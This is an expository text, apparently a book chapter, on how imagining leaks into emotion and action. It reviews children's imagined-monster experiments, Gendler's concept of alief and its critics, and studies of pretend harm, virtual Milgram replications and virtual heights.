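Bourchier and Davis objected that when the children in Golomb and Galasso's first study learned that the game was over, they also got new toys, which gave them less reason to bother with an empty box. The adult's presence may have mattered too, since children may not want to seem naughty, and Subbotsky had found that they show less magical thinking when an adult is there. Bourchier and Davis's own experiment counts against the idea that children are merely continuing to play, because many still opened the boxes after the experimenters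 had explicitly ended the pretense and left.

Galyer's two experiments help to distinguish children who return to a box to play from those who return to check what is inside. She made the box part of a pretend treasure hunt, and in the second experiment 60 four- and five-year-olds heard that it held a monster or a kitten. One group then looked inside, another was reminded in an ordinary voice that the creature was only pretend, and the third got no information. Galyer put the closed box to one side, continued the treasure hunt for three minutes, and watched which children returned to the box.

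About four in ten of the children went to the box. Some used it as a prop. One boy wanted to lock the "baddies" in it and dropped his toy in without looking. Others left the treasure hunt to find out what was inside. One girl announced that it was time to open the box, looked in, and reported that the monster was gone. None of the children who checked had already looked inside before the game. Some had only heard the reminder, and others had no information. Only nine children checked, so the result is fragile. Still, it is hard to explain if the children were only playing, because having already seen the empty box shouldn't then affect whether they checked. The children who checked apparently wanted to know what was inside, and the reminder wasn't enough for those who had heard it.

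The children in the 1991 experiment had also seen that the box was empty, and some were afraid anyway. But they had looked before they imagined the monster, not afterwards like the children in Galyer's study, so having looked couldn't reassure any who wondered whether anything had changed since.

Galyer found no difference between the monster and the kitten in how interested children were, how many came back or how many checked. Like the results with the fairy and the ice cream, this suggests that fear doesn't draw children to the box. Availability and curiosity could each explain the results, and neither requires children to be confused about what imagining can do. The two are difficult to tell apart, because a child who thinks there is a 5% chance of a kitten may behave just like one who thinks there is no chance but wants to be sure, or wants to see what the adult is up to.

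### Fear without belief

Emotion, unlike curiosity, explains why a child would choose a stick over a finger, or beg an adult not to leave. On this explanation, picturing a monster frightens the child, and the fear affects what the child is willing to do, even though the child has no false belief about the box. Woolley has argued that researchers who watch children's behavior may be misreading such emotional reactions as mistakes about reality.

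Most of the evidence that children fear what they imagine comes from children who kept away from it. At the pretend picnic, some children with a pretend monster in the box hid behind the experimenter or clutched her hand, while no child with a pretend bunny did anything similar. Golomb and Galasso noticed real fear in children who had clearly said that monsters were pretend. In Bourchier and Davis's experiment, the children who later opened boxes alone had earlier approached the animals they liked and avoided the ones they disliked. These were real kinds of animal, so doubts about whether monsters exist can't explain the avoidance.

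Galyer expected the same result but mostly didn't find it. In her first experiment, she introduced 30 children to a pretend monster and a pretend kitten, each in a box, and asked them to put a hand into each box without looking. Only two children refused with the monster, and the same two refused with the kitten. Signs of negative emotion appeared in 30% of children with the monster and 21% with the kitten, but the difference was not significant. She points out that faces and voices may not show everything a child feels, because a child who wants the game to continue has a reason to keep smiling.

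Her monster may also have been less frightening because the children were free to change it, and many did. In the second experiment, 37% of those with a monster made it less threatening, for instance by deciding that it was a baby and so friendly. None of the children with a kitten made it less threatening. At the picnic, children had likewise said that the monster had no teeth, or that monsters liked them. They did this whether they called the creature real or pretend, so their need to make it safer doesn't seem to have depended on their answer.

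The children who looked into the box and the children who wanted company were probably responding to different things. Fear best explains why some children wanted company. This kind of leakage matters most for the rest of this subject because it affected what children did. However, the studies suggest that only a minority of children show it strongly, and that it depends a good deal on how the adult tells the story.

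### Monsters at bedtime

Children also frighten themselves outside psychology experiments. In *Interview with Alison Bourchier* (Smyth, 2001), Bourchier recalled being "completely terrified" as a child of the monsters she imagined under her bed.

Surveys tend to combine imaginary creatures with other fears, so it is hard to say how common fear of imaginary monsters is at each age. *Sleep‐related disorders in children*, a review, reports nighttime fears, including fears of burglars and natural disasters, in 59% of four- to six-year-olds, 85% of seven- to nine-year-olds and 80% of ten- to twelve-year-olds. *Nighttime fears in children* studied 34 children who were already afraid at night, so its percentages don't apply to children in general. Half of them worried about monsters, ghosts or other imaginary creatures, 47% about robbers, kidnappers or murderers, and 65% about the dark. More than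 a quarter had had their fears for at least seven years, so they were not all preschoolers.

Other evidence shows children's fears shifting from imaginary dangers to realistic ones. *(Why) Do You Like Scary Movies?*, a review of research on horror films, describes a study in which children drew what they were afraid of. Between kindergarten and age 11 or 12, drawings of imaginary things became less common and drawings of realistic injuries more common. The shift is gradual and incomplete. In *Research on Alleviating Children's Nighttime Fear Using a Digital Game*, zombies scored almost as high as kidnappers (82% against 84%) in questionnaires from 35 children.

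Children also fear real things that are unlikely to harm them. In *What Children Fear*, Maurer (1965) found that almost all five- and six-year-olds, and more than half of those aged seven to twelve, named animals when asked what there was to be afraid of. They mostly mentioned snakes, lions and tigers, which posed little danger to American children in their daily lives. Knowing that lions exist doesn't explain why children fear them more than traffic. The fear seems to depend on the content of the idea as well as on whether it is true.

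Knowledge about what is real may still offer some protection. Zisenwine, Kaplan and colleagues found that children with nighttime fears were worse at telling fantasy from reality than other children, especially at younger ages. According to Live Science's *Fearful Kids Can't Separate Fantasy from Reality*, the researchers interviewed children and parents about the fears and asked the children to judge pictures of real and mythical beings. Children who are unsure whether monsters exist may have more to fear at night, but being afraid may also give children a reason to take monsters seriously.

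### What changes with age

Sayfan and Lagattuta (2009) had 48 children of about four, five and seven listen to stories in which a child, alone or with someone else, came across what looked like a real or an imaginary frightening creature. The children then said how scared the child in the story would be and what might help. According to The Psychologist, four- and five-year-olds more often suggested acting within the pretense, such as fighting a dragon with a sword, while older children more often suggested remembering that ghosts aren't real.

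Fighting the dragon with a sword makes sense if fear responds to what a person imagines, whether or not they believe it. It need not mean that the child is confused about what is real. A child who imagines beating the dragon, or decides that the monster has no teeth, has replaced a frightening idea with a less frightening one. The older children leave the monster as it is and remind themselves that it belongs to a story, which amounts to using quarantine on purpose. Adults do something similar when they tell themselves that the blood in a film is only ketchup.

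Older children in the study also better understood that a person's own mind can cause and relieve fear. This might explain why telling a four-year-old that monsters don't exist so often fails to help. The child may already agree but not yet know how to use that fact to calm down. The study can't settle this, because the children were giving advice to someone in a story. When children in the research on the digital game described what they did themselves, the most common answers were getting help from their family, hiding, thinking about something else and shouting.

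Children get better at telling what is real as they age, most clearly between three and five, when they become surer that monsters are pretend and stop expecting imagined pencils to turn up in boxes. But confusion about what is real can't fully explain their fear, since four-year-olds in the box experiments mostly answered correctly and some were frightened anyway. Later improvements in knowledge did not stop children from looking in the boxes either.

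The fear does not seem to fade in the same way. More children report nighttime fears at seven to nine than at four to six, though their fears shift from monsters to burglars. What children imagine also depends on what adults suggest to them. In the 1991 experiments, for example, the monster was an adult's idea. Harris (2022), in *Children's Imagination*, argues that children left to themselves mostly imagine realistic things, but that fantastical ideas from adults can influence how they see the world.

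That leaves control over the feeling, which probably changes most after the age of five. The evidence for this is weaker than for the change in knowledge, because it comes from what children recommend rather than how quickly they recover from a fright. It does fit the behavior of adults, who may watch a horror film through their fingers even though they know the monster doesn't exist.

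## Alief and rival explanations of the leak

A child who says that a monster is only pretend, then begs an adult not to leave, is acting against her own stated belief. Adults do the same, often when nobody has asked them to imagine anything. Gendler came to attribute this behavior to a kind of mental state that she thought philosophers had overlooked, which she named *alief*. She also came to see imaginative contagion as a special case of something like alief. If she is right, one mechanism could explain many of the ways pretense leaks into feeling and action. Other philosophers deny that alief exists and explain the leaks by beliefs, mental images or a mixture of ordinary mental states.

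### Acting against belief

*Alief and Belief* (Gendler, 2008) begins with the Grand Canyon Skywalk, a glass walkway that extends 70 feet from the canyon's rim, about 4,000 feet above its floor. Soon after it opened in 2007, a reporter saw a visitor clutching the glass wall with one hand and a security guard's arm with the other, afraid to move toward the transparent center. Gendler argues that nobody would willingly step onto such a platform if they had the slightest doubt that it would hold. Visitors believe that the walkway is safe, but they also *alieve* something like "Not a safe place to be! Get off!!"

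The psychologist Paul Rozin and his colleagues found other cases. They gave people a square of good chocolate fudge to eat, then offered two more pieces of the same fudge, one shaped like a muffin and the other like realistic dog feces. People knew that the pieces differed only in shape, but they were very reluctant to eat the second one. In similar experiments, people balked at soup from a brand-new bedpan and at juice that an experimenter had stirred with a sterilized dead cockroach. People also threw darts less accurately at photographs of people they liked than at neutral faces.

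Alief need not involve fear or disgust. Gendler once left her wallet in New Haven and had to borrow cash from a friend in Baltimore. While explaining that she needed the money because she didn't have her wallet, she searched her bag for the wallet to put the money in.

Gendler rejects several familiar explanations. The people in these cases aren't deceiving others or themselves, since they readily say what they believe. They aren't hedging against a small risk either. Someone who throws a dart at a friend's photograph isn't relieved afterwards to find the friend unharmed. Nor have they forgotten the facts. Gendler was talking about her missing wallet as she looked for it. Her argument that people aren't in doubt is convincing for adults with fudge, but weaker for four-year-olds with monsters, since many children of that age are unsure whether monsters exist.

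The philosopher H. H. Price described a related state, which he called half-belief. In his example, a man who steps into a muddy street to avoid walking under a ladder will walk under it without a qualm if he is about to miss his train. Gendler replies that people can't drop an alief in this way. If her child were in danger on the far side of a glass bridge, she would cross it, but she would still shudder.

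### What an alief is

Gendler's tentative definition is that a typical alief is "a mental state with associatively linked content that is representational, affective and behavioral". Something in the person's surroundings or in their own mind activates it, whether or not they notice. Each part of the definition needs some explanation:

- **Associatively linked content.** The parts of an alief tend to become active together because past experience, either the person's own or their ancestors', has connected them. Gendler uses "content" loosely, to include feelings and impulses as well as ideas.
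- **Representational, affective and behavioral.** On the Skywalk, a visitor sees what looks like a cliff edge, feels afraid and gets ready to step back. The alief prepares the movement and makes it more likely, but does not include carrying it out. Gendler allows that some aliefs may lack one of the three parts.
- **Activated by surroundings or by the mind.** A sight can activate an alief, but so can a thought.
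- **Occurrent or dispositional.** An alief is occurrent while it is active. It is dispositional if the right trigger would activate it. Nearly everyone has a dispositional alief about vomit, and reading the word may produce a mild occurrent one.

Alief is so named because it is associative, automatic and arational, meaning neither rational nor irrational. Gendler thinks that other animals have aliefs too, and that aliefs develop before beliefs. Her second paper on the subject, *Alief in Action (and Reaction)* (2008), describes an alief more simply, as roughly an innate or habitual tendency to respond to an apparent stimulus in a particular way.

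For pretense, the most important part of the definition is that thoughts can activate aliefs. If perception alone could activate them, alief might explain why people fear a monster on a screen, but not why a child fears one she imagined.

Strictly speaking, a person alieves the whole combination of idea, feeling and impulse. More loosely, we can say that visitors believe the glass is safe but alieve that it is dangerous. The loose wording is easier to use, but it makes an alief sound like a second belief that contradicts the first, and some critics think that is what an alief is.

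### Sugar labeled "not poison"

Gendler's main evidence that alief differs from imagining comes from two experiments with sugar. In the first, people watched Rozin's team pour sugar into two bottles, then chose which bottle to label "sugar" and which "sodium cyanide". They were reluctant to eat sugar from the bottle they had labeled cyanide, though they knew this was foolish.

Imagination could explain this result. Gendler follows the philosopher David Velleman in saying that to *accept* something is to regard it as true in some way, as people do when they imagine it or believe it. A person who labels a bottle "cyanide" may imagine that it contains cyanide, and in that sense accept that it does.

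A follow-up four years later made this explanation harder to defend. An experimenter poured sugar into two brown bottles and told each participant it was sugar. Participants again attached the labels themselves. One label read "sucrose, table sugar", and the other read "not sodium cyanide, not poison" and had a red skull and crossbones, also preceded by "not". The experimenter then stirred half a spoonful from each bottle into a separate cup of red Kool-Aid. Participants were considerably more reluctant to drink from the cup with the "not poison" sugar, though the effect was somewhat weaker than in the first experiment.

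These participants believed that the bottle did not contain cyanide, and the label prompted them to imagine the same thing. Gendler concludes from this that an alief does not involve accepting anything as true, even in imagination. In her view, the word "cyanide" activated thoughts of danger and an impulse to avoid the bottle, and the word "not" didn't cancel them.

Someone might reply that people have to imagine poison briefly to understand "not poison". Gendler asks how imagining something they have already negated, and disbelieved all along, could make them hesitate over a drink. Her challenge is fair but not conclusive, because a brief imagining could start a feeling that outlasts it. The experiment is better evidence that the reluctance depended on the words and the picture than that a new kind of mental state caused it.

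Gendler also argues more generally that if someone knows two descriptions mean the same thing and keeps this in mind, then to imagine one is to imagine the other. Alief can differ between the two descriptions even then, so she calls it *hyperopaque*. A person with a superstitious fear of 13 may feel nothing at "7 + 6", and "safe to consume" may activate quite different associations from "not poison".

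She also points out that people can imagine almost anything at will but cannot choose their aliefs, which depend on associations they already have. There is nothing wrong with imagining what one disbelieves, but a conflict between alief and belief is a kind of incoherence, though not always one that a person should try to remove.

Alief gives a simple description of Charles, the man who shrieks at the green slime in a horror film. He believes he is safe in a cinema, but alieves that a dangerous creature is coming and gets ready to flee. Gendler adds that the mechanisms behind emotion seem fairly insensitive to whether a situation is real, imagined or even denied. This supports Scarantino's claim that Charles's body is preparing to escape. Alief is less helpful with pity for Anna Karenina, which changes as the reader learns more about her.

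### Mandelbaum's dilemma

The philosopher Eric Mandelbaum (2013), in *Against Alief*, objects that Gendler never settles what kind of idea an alief contains. It might be propositional, like the thought *that bottle contains cyanide*, which can be true or false and serve as a premise in reasoning. Or it might be merely associative, a string of ideas such as *cyanide, danger, avoid*, each bringing the next to mind. Mandelbaum argues that either answer creates problems for the concept of alief.

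If aliefs are propositional, he sees nothing to distinguish them from beliefs, so "alief" would be only a new name for something familiar. Someone who believes that there is a tiger in the bed is also afraid and ready to run. Beliefs, too, can be unconscious or dispositional, and a sight or a thought can activate them.

If aliefs are merely associative, they can't explain the experiments. People avoided one particular bottle rather than everything around them. Thinking *cyanide, danger, avoid* would not specify what to avoid, so Mandelbaum concludes that they must have had a structured thought about that bottle. He contrasts this with an experiment in which holding a warm cup of coffee made people friendlier in general, so the effect wasn't specific to the coffee.

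This "binding" argument is not decisive, because the thing that triggers a response can also determine its direction. A hand jerks back from a hot pan and not from the table, and we can explain this without the thought *that pan is hot*. Mandelbaum would have to show that the bottle's label could not trigger and direct a response in the same way.

Mandelbaum's second argument against associative aliefs is that the states behind these cases seem to take part in reasoning. Fans will pay a lot for clothing that an admired celebrity has worn, but far less if someone has washed it since. They don't openly believe that George Clooney leaves an essence in a bandana, but Mandelbaum thinks they believe it unconsciously and infer that washing removes it. He argues that a mere association between Clooney and the bandana would not give washing any special importance.

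The evidence is less clear than he suggests. A collector may simply prefer an object in the state in which the celebrity left it. And in one case Gendler cites, people hesitate to wear a *laundered* shirt that someone they dislike has worn. If they unconsciously reasoned that washing removes a person's essence, they should have hesitated less. They might believe unconsciously that washing removes only some of the essence, but a hidden belief that flexible could explain almost any result.

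Mandelbaum also calls the claim that imagination can activate aliefs a "serious amendment" to the theory, since automatic reactions are useful mainly for responding quickly to real dangers. But Gendler's definition of alief already includes thoughts as triggers. It is fair to question whether it should, but that doesn't show that she has changed the theory.

He suspects that ordinary beliefs explain the cases, although people hold these beliefs unconsciously, acquired them without good reasons and contradict them when they speak. To show that alief is something new, he says, its supporters would have to find a state with propositional content that habit can change but evidence cannot. Even that would be difficult, because beliefs often resist evidence too. For example, some doomsday cults become more confident after their predictions fail.

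Phobias come close to what he asks for, since exposure reduces them and argument mostly does not. But if a fear of dogs is just an association between dogs and danger, explaining why it resists argument doesn't require a new kind of mental state.

### One state or three?

An alief consists of an idea, a feeling and an impulse, so the term may just name three ordinary states that occur together. Gendler replies that needing three terms to describe something doesn't show that it has three separate parts. She suggests that a baby might even start with a single undivided state of mother, comfort and sucking, and later develop separate beliefs, desires and imaginings from it.

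Her reply shows that alief could be a single state, but Mandelbaum objects that its being a single state explains nothing. On the Skywalk, the feeling explains why people are afraid and the impulse explains why they step back, so combining the two into one state adds no further explanation.

The philosopher Jennifer Nagel is more sympathetic in *Gendler on alief* (2011), but has a related doubt. She observes that the parts of an alief seem to follow one another. The sight of the drop causes anxiety, and the anxiety makes the visitor hesitate. This suggests that the best explanation would describe how the parts interact. Nagel thinks alief could still be useful if it had some distinctive feature. She finds two candidates in Gendler's work, but questions both: unlike a belief, an alief does not have to be accurate, and it can lead to action without a desire.

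Gut reactions are sometimes more accurate than beliefs, although Gendler's examples make alief look worse than belief at tracking reality, since the glass does hold. In the Iowa Gambling Task, people choose cards from four decks, two of which lose money in the long run. Antoine Bechara and colleagues found that players began to sweat slightly when about to choose from the losing decks, and started to avoid those decks, before they could explain what was wrong with them. Later researchers argued that the players knew more than Bechara's questions had revealed, but agreed that good choices did not require conscious reasoning.

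Conscious attitudes can also move away from the truth. In one experiment, people spent an hour on tedious tasks and were then paid either $1 or $20 to tell someone else that the tasks were fun. Those paid $1 later rated the tasks as more enjoyable, apparently to justify what they had said. A later study found that the same kind of pressure changed people's stated attitudes but not their automatic ones. It is therefore too simple to say that beliefs follow the facts while aliefs lag behind.

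As for desire, people on the Skywalk may want to stay alive so strongly that even an apparent danger makes them hesitate. If so, the usual combination of a desire and a representation explains their behavior after all. Nagel also asks how alief would explain why animals behave differently around hidden food when they are hungry and when they are full. Gendler could say that hungry and full animals have different aliefs, but then she would need a great many aliefs. Or she could say that desire affects what an alief does, but that would weaken her reason for introducing alief.

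Spider phobia is Nagel's best example. People with the phobia know that household spiders are harmless but still refuse a treat if a spider has touched its sealed wrapper, which is the kind of behavior alief should explain. But de Jong and colleagues (2003) found no significant difference between people with and without the phobia on tests of their automatic associations with spiders. They concluded that most people override the negative association, while people with the phobia do not. Gendler could accept that everyone has the same alief about spiders, but then alief doesn't explain why one person runs from a spider and another catches it in a glass. A theory of leakage needs to explain that difference.

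### Explaining the cases without alief

Gregory Currie and Anna Ichino argue that Gendler is wrong to look for a single state behind all her cases. They would explain some by belief or desire and others by imagination or perception. They accept that a few cases probably involve representations in parts of the mind that a person cannot simply report on, but deny that any case requires alief as Gendler defines it. They also reject her argument from hyperopacity.

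Gendler's examples do look like a mixed group. She attributes dizziness on the Skywalk to a mismatch between vision and the sense of balance, which has little in common with reaching for a wallet out of habit. Currie and Ichino also don't have to agree with Mandelbaum that people secretly believe in magic. Ichino (2014) doubts that most superstitions are beliefs, and suspects that few educated adults really believe that walking under a ladder brings bad luck.

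The philosopher J. Robert Thompson's *Believe It or Not* (2016) makes a similar case for restraint. It notes that existing theories already distinguish a considered judgment from an implicit belief that a person has not put into words. The two can conflict, and this alone does not call for a new category. If every puzzling action justified a new kind of state, we would soon have a great many.

A mixed explanation fits the examples best, but it is hard to test unless philosophers say in advance which state they expect in each case. Otherwise, they can choose whichever state suits the case. Albahari (2014) tries to provide a principled way of choosing. She accepts that alief is a real category but thinks it explains less than Gendler claims, and suggests that a person with a phobia of heights may need a different explanation from someone who merely hesitates on the glass.

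Gendler's confidence that alief is widespread also depended partly on social priming. She wrote that hundreds of studies had established the phenomenon beyond reasonable doubt, but much of that research later failed to replicate. Her argument now relies more on Rozin's cases and the Skywalk, which do not depend on social priming.

### Believing first and rejecting later

According to the "Spinozan" account, named after the philosopher Baruch Spinoza, people cannot consider an idea without first believing it. Rejecting it is a second step that takes effort. The psychologist Daniel Gilbert developed this account in 1991, and Mandelbaum later defended it. On this view, pretense leaks because people briefly believe what they imagine. The child who thinks of a monster in the box believes in it until she rejects the thought.

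This would also explain the "not poison" label. To understand it, a person has to think of the bottle as containing poison, and so believes this before rejecting it. If the rejection is incomplete, some reluctance remains.

Rivadulla-Duró objects that people with a phobia of dogs have heard and thought many times that dogs are harmless. If considering this idea made them believe it, and belief controlled their fear, they should have improved. One patient with claustrophobia was afraid that the world would end while he was trapped in an elevator. Reasoning with him failed because his therapists had to admit that this was possible, however unlikely. They suggested working on his mental image instead.

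Images can also upset people when the accompanying idea is harmless. If you vividly picture someone who looks exactly like your partner kissing a stranger, you will probably feel a pang, even though you know the person in the picture is not your partner. It is hard to see which belief could cause the pang, since you were asked to suppose only that a lookalike kissed someone.

### Taking images at face value

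Rivadulla-Duró's own explanation, the Prima Facie View, concerns visual images and builds on the psychologist Stephen Kosslyn's model of how people form them. In that model, what people see and what they picture both appear on a kind of inner screen, the visual buffer. To identify an object quickly, associative memory compares the shapes on the screen with stored patterns. Rivadulla-Duró proposes that this memory ignores where the shapes came from, so an imagined dog activates the same associations as a real one. Other systems keep track of the source. They let a person know that the dog is imaginary and can reduce the fear once it has started.

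The same process would apply to a slime on a cinema screen, a photograph used as a dartboard or fudge shaped like dog feces. It can also explain effects that last after the imagining stops. People have the same associations with imagined dogs as with real ones, so a change in their associations with one also affects how they respond to the other. Suppose someone sees a neighbor digging in his garden at night and, as a joke, repeatedly pictures him burying a corpse. The neighbor may start to seem sinister, and the person may go to someone else to borrow an egg. They may even take their unease as a sign that the neighbor once did something to deserve it.

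Rivadulla-Duró cites a television interview in which Martha Stewart said she stopped seeing Anthony Hopkins after he played the cannibal Hannibal Lecter. Although she knew he had been acting, she couldn't imagine taking him to her isolated house in Maine without thinking of Lecter eating. A funny story on a talk show is weak evidence, but many people will recognize the feeling.

Rivadulla-Duró prefers this view to alief because it needs no new kind of mental state and explains how imagining can have lasting effects, while Gendler doesn't describe how aliefs change. The criticism of Gendler is slightly unfair, because she says that people can form new associations by getting used to doing what an alief opposes. But she doesn't explain how imagining alone could achieve this.

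The Prima Facie View explains fewer cases than alief does. It doesn't obviously explain reactions to words, though the skull and crossbones on the "not poison" label may help it explain that case, since the word "not" leaves the picture unchanged. It has more trouble with the finding that people with aphantasia can unlearn a fear by imagining its object, because they do so without mental pictures. The view may be right about images but leave out other ways thoughts affect feelings.

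### When a reminder should help

These accounts imply different effects of saying "it's only pretend". The predictions below are inferences from each account, not results of experiments comparing them.

| Account | What a reminder should do | What should work better |
|---|---|---|
| Alief | Help the person act against the impulse, but leave the impulse in place | Practice, or removing the trigger |
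| Spinozan belief | Remove the effect, if the person has enough attention to reject the idea | More time and fewer distractions |
| Mandelbaum's hidden beliefs | Do little, unless it bears on the hidden belief | Information that makes sense given that belief, such as that someone has washed the shirt |
| Prima Facie View | Weaken the feeling after it starts, but leave new associations in place | Picturing something different |
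| A mixture of states | Work in some cases and not in others | Whatever suits the state involved |

On all of these accounts, an immediate jolt of fear may survive a reminder, so seeing a viewer jump at a film they know is fiction doesn't help to decide between the accounts. Reactions after that first jolt are more informative. If Gilbert is right, reminders should fail mainly when people are tired or distracted. If Gendler is right, even a rested person concentrating on the truth should feel some reluctance, as Rozin's participants apparently did.

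Alief also implies that the wording of a reassurance matters. Since "not poison" can make people think of poison, telling a frightened child "there's no monster in the box" might work less well than saying "the box is empty". An experiment could test this easily. If the leak comes from hidden beliefs, as Mandelbaum proposes, "the monster has gone home" might work better than either, because it gives the child a reason to relax even if part of her mind thinks the monster exists. Children's own habit of deciding that the monster is a baby, or has no teeth, fits this explanation. It fits the others almost as well, since a toothless monster is also less frightening to picture and activates milder associations.

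The experiments with fiction labels slightly favor accounts in which reminding people that a story is fictional weakens their feelings without removing them. However, many participants doubted the labels, so these experiments are a poor test of any theory.

Reminders are least likely to help with associations that have already formed. Telling Stewart that Hopkins was acting would have given her no new information. The Spinozan account is more promising for false facts that people pick up from stories, because these are definite claims that a reminder can prompt a reader to reject.

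## How far the leak reaches action

A frightening film can make people jump, but they don't phone the police about the monster. Between these two extremes are several other ways of acting on a pretense, and they depend to different degrees on what a person believes. It helps to separate four grades of action:

- **Reflex and startle.** The person flinches or sways before they have time to decide anything.
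- **Hesitation or avoidance.** The person hangs back from something they know is harmless, as some children did with a box in which they had imagined a monster.
- **Managing the feeling.** The person covers their eyes or closes the book to make the experience less unpleasant.
- **Deliberate action on the pretended content.** The person does something that would make sense only if the content were real, such as calling the police about a murder on stage.

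Managing the feeling is not belief-discordant because it deals with the fear and not with the monster, as Sacco argued about hiding behind a pillow. Some startles are not leakage either, because a bang from a cinema's speakers is a real noise that would make people jump without any story. Some deliberate acts that a story prompts also fall outside the fourth grade. In an example from Humbert-Droz and colleagues, someone who has watched a vampire film locks the door and checks that nobody is lurking outside. That person may be thinking of burglars rather than vampires.

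Researchers have tested where the leak stops by having adults do seemingly harmful things to a victim they know is not being hurt, or by putting the adults somewhere that only looks dangerous.

### Pretending to hurt someone

In *Simulating Murder*, Cushman, Gray and colleagues (2012) divided 108 adults into three groups. One group carried out five pretend attacks. They hit a man's shin with a hammer (he wore a plastic pipe under a fake trouser leg), smashed a rubber hand with a rock, fired a replica handgun in the man's face, drew a rubber knife across his throat, and smacked a lifelike baby doll against a table. A second group watched someone else do these things. The third made similar movements that harmed nobody even in pretense, such as hammering an imaginary nail or slicing a cardboard loaf.

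Before each action, the experimenter said that it was pretend and that no harm would occur, then left the participant to think about it for a minute. The researchers measured total peripheral resistance, which rises when blood vessels narrow under stress. The table gives the average change from each person's resting level:

| Group | Before the action | After the action |
|---|---|---|
| Performed pretend harm | 75 | 47 |
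| Watched pretend harm | 34 | 10 |
| Performed harmless actions | 29 | −28 |

While participants waited for the first action, resistance rose by about 90 in those who were going to perform an attack and by about 30 in the other two groups.

Cushman and colleagues conclude that people dislike the action itself, not only its expected result. Participants who acted had a stronger physical response than those who watched, and the responses should have been equal if participants were reacting only to the thought of the victim's pain. However, in questionnaires afterwards, those who watched reported feeling just as bad as those who acted.

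Participants might also reasonably have worried about missing the pipe with the hammer and hitting a stranger's shin, but this cannot easily explain the whole result. The researchers took measurements at the first, third and fifth actions and found no significant difference between earlier and later actions, even though the later ones used a replica gun and a doll. A bigger weakness is that the researchers don't report asking participants whether they believed the experimenter's assurances.

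The stress rarely led people to refuse altogether. Participants were free to skip any action, and only one declined to perform any of them.

McDonald, Defever and Navarrete (2017), in *Killing for the greater good*, put 222 students in a virtual version of the trolley problem, where killing one person would save five from a runaway railcar. In one scene, participants could pull a lever to divert the railcar toward one person. In another, they could stop it only by pushing a man off a platform onto the track. Nearly everyone pulled the lever (93%), but only 52% pushed the man.

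In an earlier survey, 85% of people judged it permissible to pull the lever and only 12% to push the man. The comparison is rough because the survey measured moral judgments and the simulation recorded choices. Participants in the simulation had also practiced pushing barrels off the same platform, which may have made pushing seem expected. Still, the gap between the survey and the simulation suggests that some people will do things in a simulation that they would condemn in real life, as we would expect if quarantine mostly works.

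The 48% who did not push are harder to interpret. They may have felt a real reluctance to shove a digital man, which would be leakage. Or they may have treated the scene as a moral test and done what they thought they should do in reality, which would be mirroring. Skin conductance doesn't show which explanation is right. Among 94 people who acted in both scenes, it was higher before the push than after it, which fits a reaction that holds people back. But it also rose in the platform scene when nobody needed to push the man, and differences in skin conductance did not significantly explain why fewer people pushed than pulled.

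### Giving shocks to a virtual woman

In the psychologist Stanley Milgram's obedience experiments of the 1960s, an experimenter told participants to give a stranger increasingly strong electric shocks for wrong answers in a memory test. The shocks were fake, but participants thought they were real. In one version, 65% of the 40 participants continued to the maximum of 450 volts.

Slater, Antley and colleagues (2006), in *A Virtual Reprise of the Stanley Milgram Obedience Experiments*, repeated the procedure with a computer-generated victim. Participants sat in a virtual-reality room with a shock machine on the desk and a real experimenter beside them. Twenty-three of them could see and hear the virtual woman throughout. She showed growing discomfort, shouted that she wanted to stop, and slumped forward near the end. The other 11 saw her only during the introductions. After that, her answers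 appeared as text and she did not protest.

Everyone in the text group gave all 20 shocks. Among those who could see and hear the woman, 17 gave all 20, three stopped after 19, and one each stopped after 18, 16 and 9. Twelve of these 23 said they had wanted to stop, compared with one of the 11 in the text group. Five of the twelve knew Milgram's work well, though this knowledge had no significant effect on the answers. The researchers excluded a participant who had quit after five shocks, so their figures may slightly understate how often people refused.

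The average heart rate of those who saw the woman rose from 70 beats per minute at rest to 78 by the end of the test. In the text group it rose from 78 to 82 at first, then fell back to 79. Both groups made the same movements and heard the same buzz with each shock, so the woman's visible distress probably caused the difference.

Participants hesitated most clearly when she stopped answering. They had been told to treat silence as a wrong answer and give a shock. When she first fell silent near the end, those who could see her waited a median of 23 seconds before saying "Incorrect", compared with 7 seconds in the text group. Eight of them read the question out again. One called "Hello? Hello?" and, apparently worried, told the experimenter that she wasn't answering.

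Slater and colleagues think participants were trying to put off the shock. Habits of conversation may explain part of the delay, since a face looking back at you seems more likely to reply than a blank space on a screen. But habit doesn't explain why so many people wanted to stop.

All the participants knew that neither the woman nor the shocks were real. In interviews, some said they had to keep reassuring themselves that nothing was really happening, and could continue only on that basis. A critic quoted in the review *Moral dilemmas in virtual reality* thought such an experience could traumatize someone despite being virtual. Such trauma would be a serious leak, but Slater and colleagues describe the distress as temporary.

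Two people in the 2006 experiment admitted to stressing the correct answers as they read them out, to help the woman. Gonzalez-Franco, Slater and colleagues (2018) measured this kind of help in *Participant concerns for the Learner in a Virtual Reality replication*. Forty male students read lists of words to a virtual male student, with the correct answer printed in capitals. Because capitals invite emphasis anyway, another 20 men read the same lists in the same virtual room with no learner. These men spoke the correct word about 4 decibels louder than the other words. The men with a learner spoke it about 6 to 7 decibels louder, depending on whether the researchers had first asked them to think about student life or about science.

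This looks like covert help from people who were still giving shocks, but people may also read more expressively when they have a listener. Ruling this out would have required a third group who read to the learner without shocking him. The men who read alone also joined the study later and were about five years older on average. Six of the 40 who gave shocks quit early.

### Standing on a virtual ledge

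Virtual heights can make people cautious even when the scene has no victim. In *Escalating risk-taking is linked to emotional habituation*, participants wore a headset and rode a virtual elevator up to a plank high above the ground. A real board, 5.5 meters long and 17.5 centimeters wide, lay in the matching position on the laboratory floor. It was one centimeter thick, so anyone who stepped off would drop only that far. Participants rated their anxiety from 0 to 10 on each of 15 trials.

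The participants took greater risks as the trials went on, and this was linked to habituation, the fading of an emotion with repetition. They had put on the headset themselves in an ordinary room, so they presumably knew from the start that they could not fall far. It is therefore unlikely that they grew bolder because that belief changed. Fading fear is a better explanation, though they were also learning what the simulation was like.

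Virtual heights also affect balance. In *The Effects of Virtual Height Exposure on Postural Control and Psychophysiological Stress*, 42 people stood on an unstable surface while a virtual open-air platform rose to as much as 40 meters. Their distress, heart rate and skin conductance increased, especially in people who feared heights. Those people also made faster balancing movements and swayed more rigidly than the others.

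Some of this swaying is a reflex, and fear need not cause it. People use what they see to keep their balance, and sight is a less reliable guide when the ground is far below. A person who wobbles on a virtual platform may be responding correctly to the image they see. The same may be true of some of the dizziness on the Skywalk.

### Would people help a character if they could?

Adults watching a tragedy do not try to save its heroine. Either they have no motivation to help her, or they are motivated but know they can't. The philosopher Derek Matravers argued for the second possibility in 1991. He held that pity for a character includes a tendency to relieve the character's suffering, and that it leads to no action only because people know they cannot affect a fictional world.

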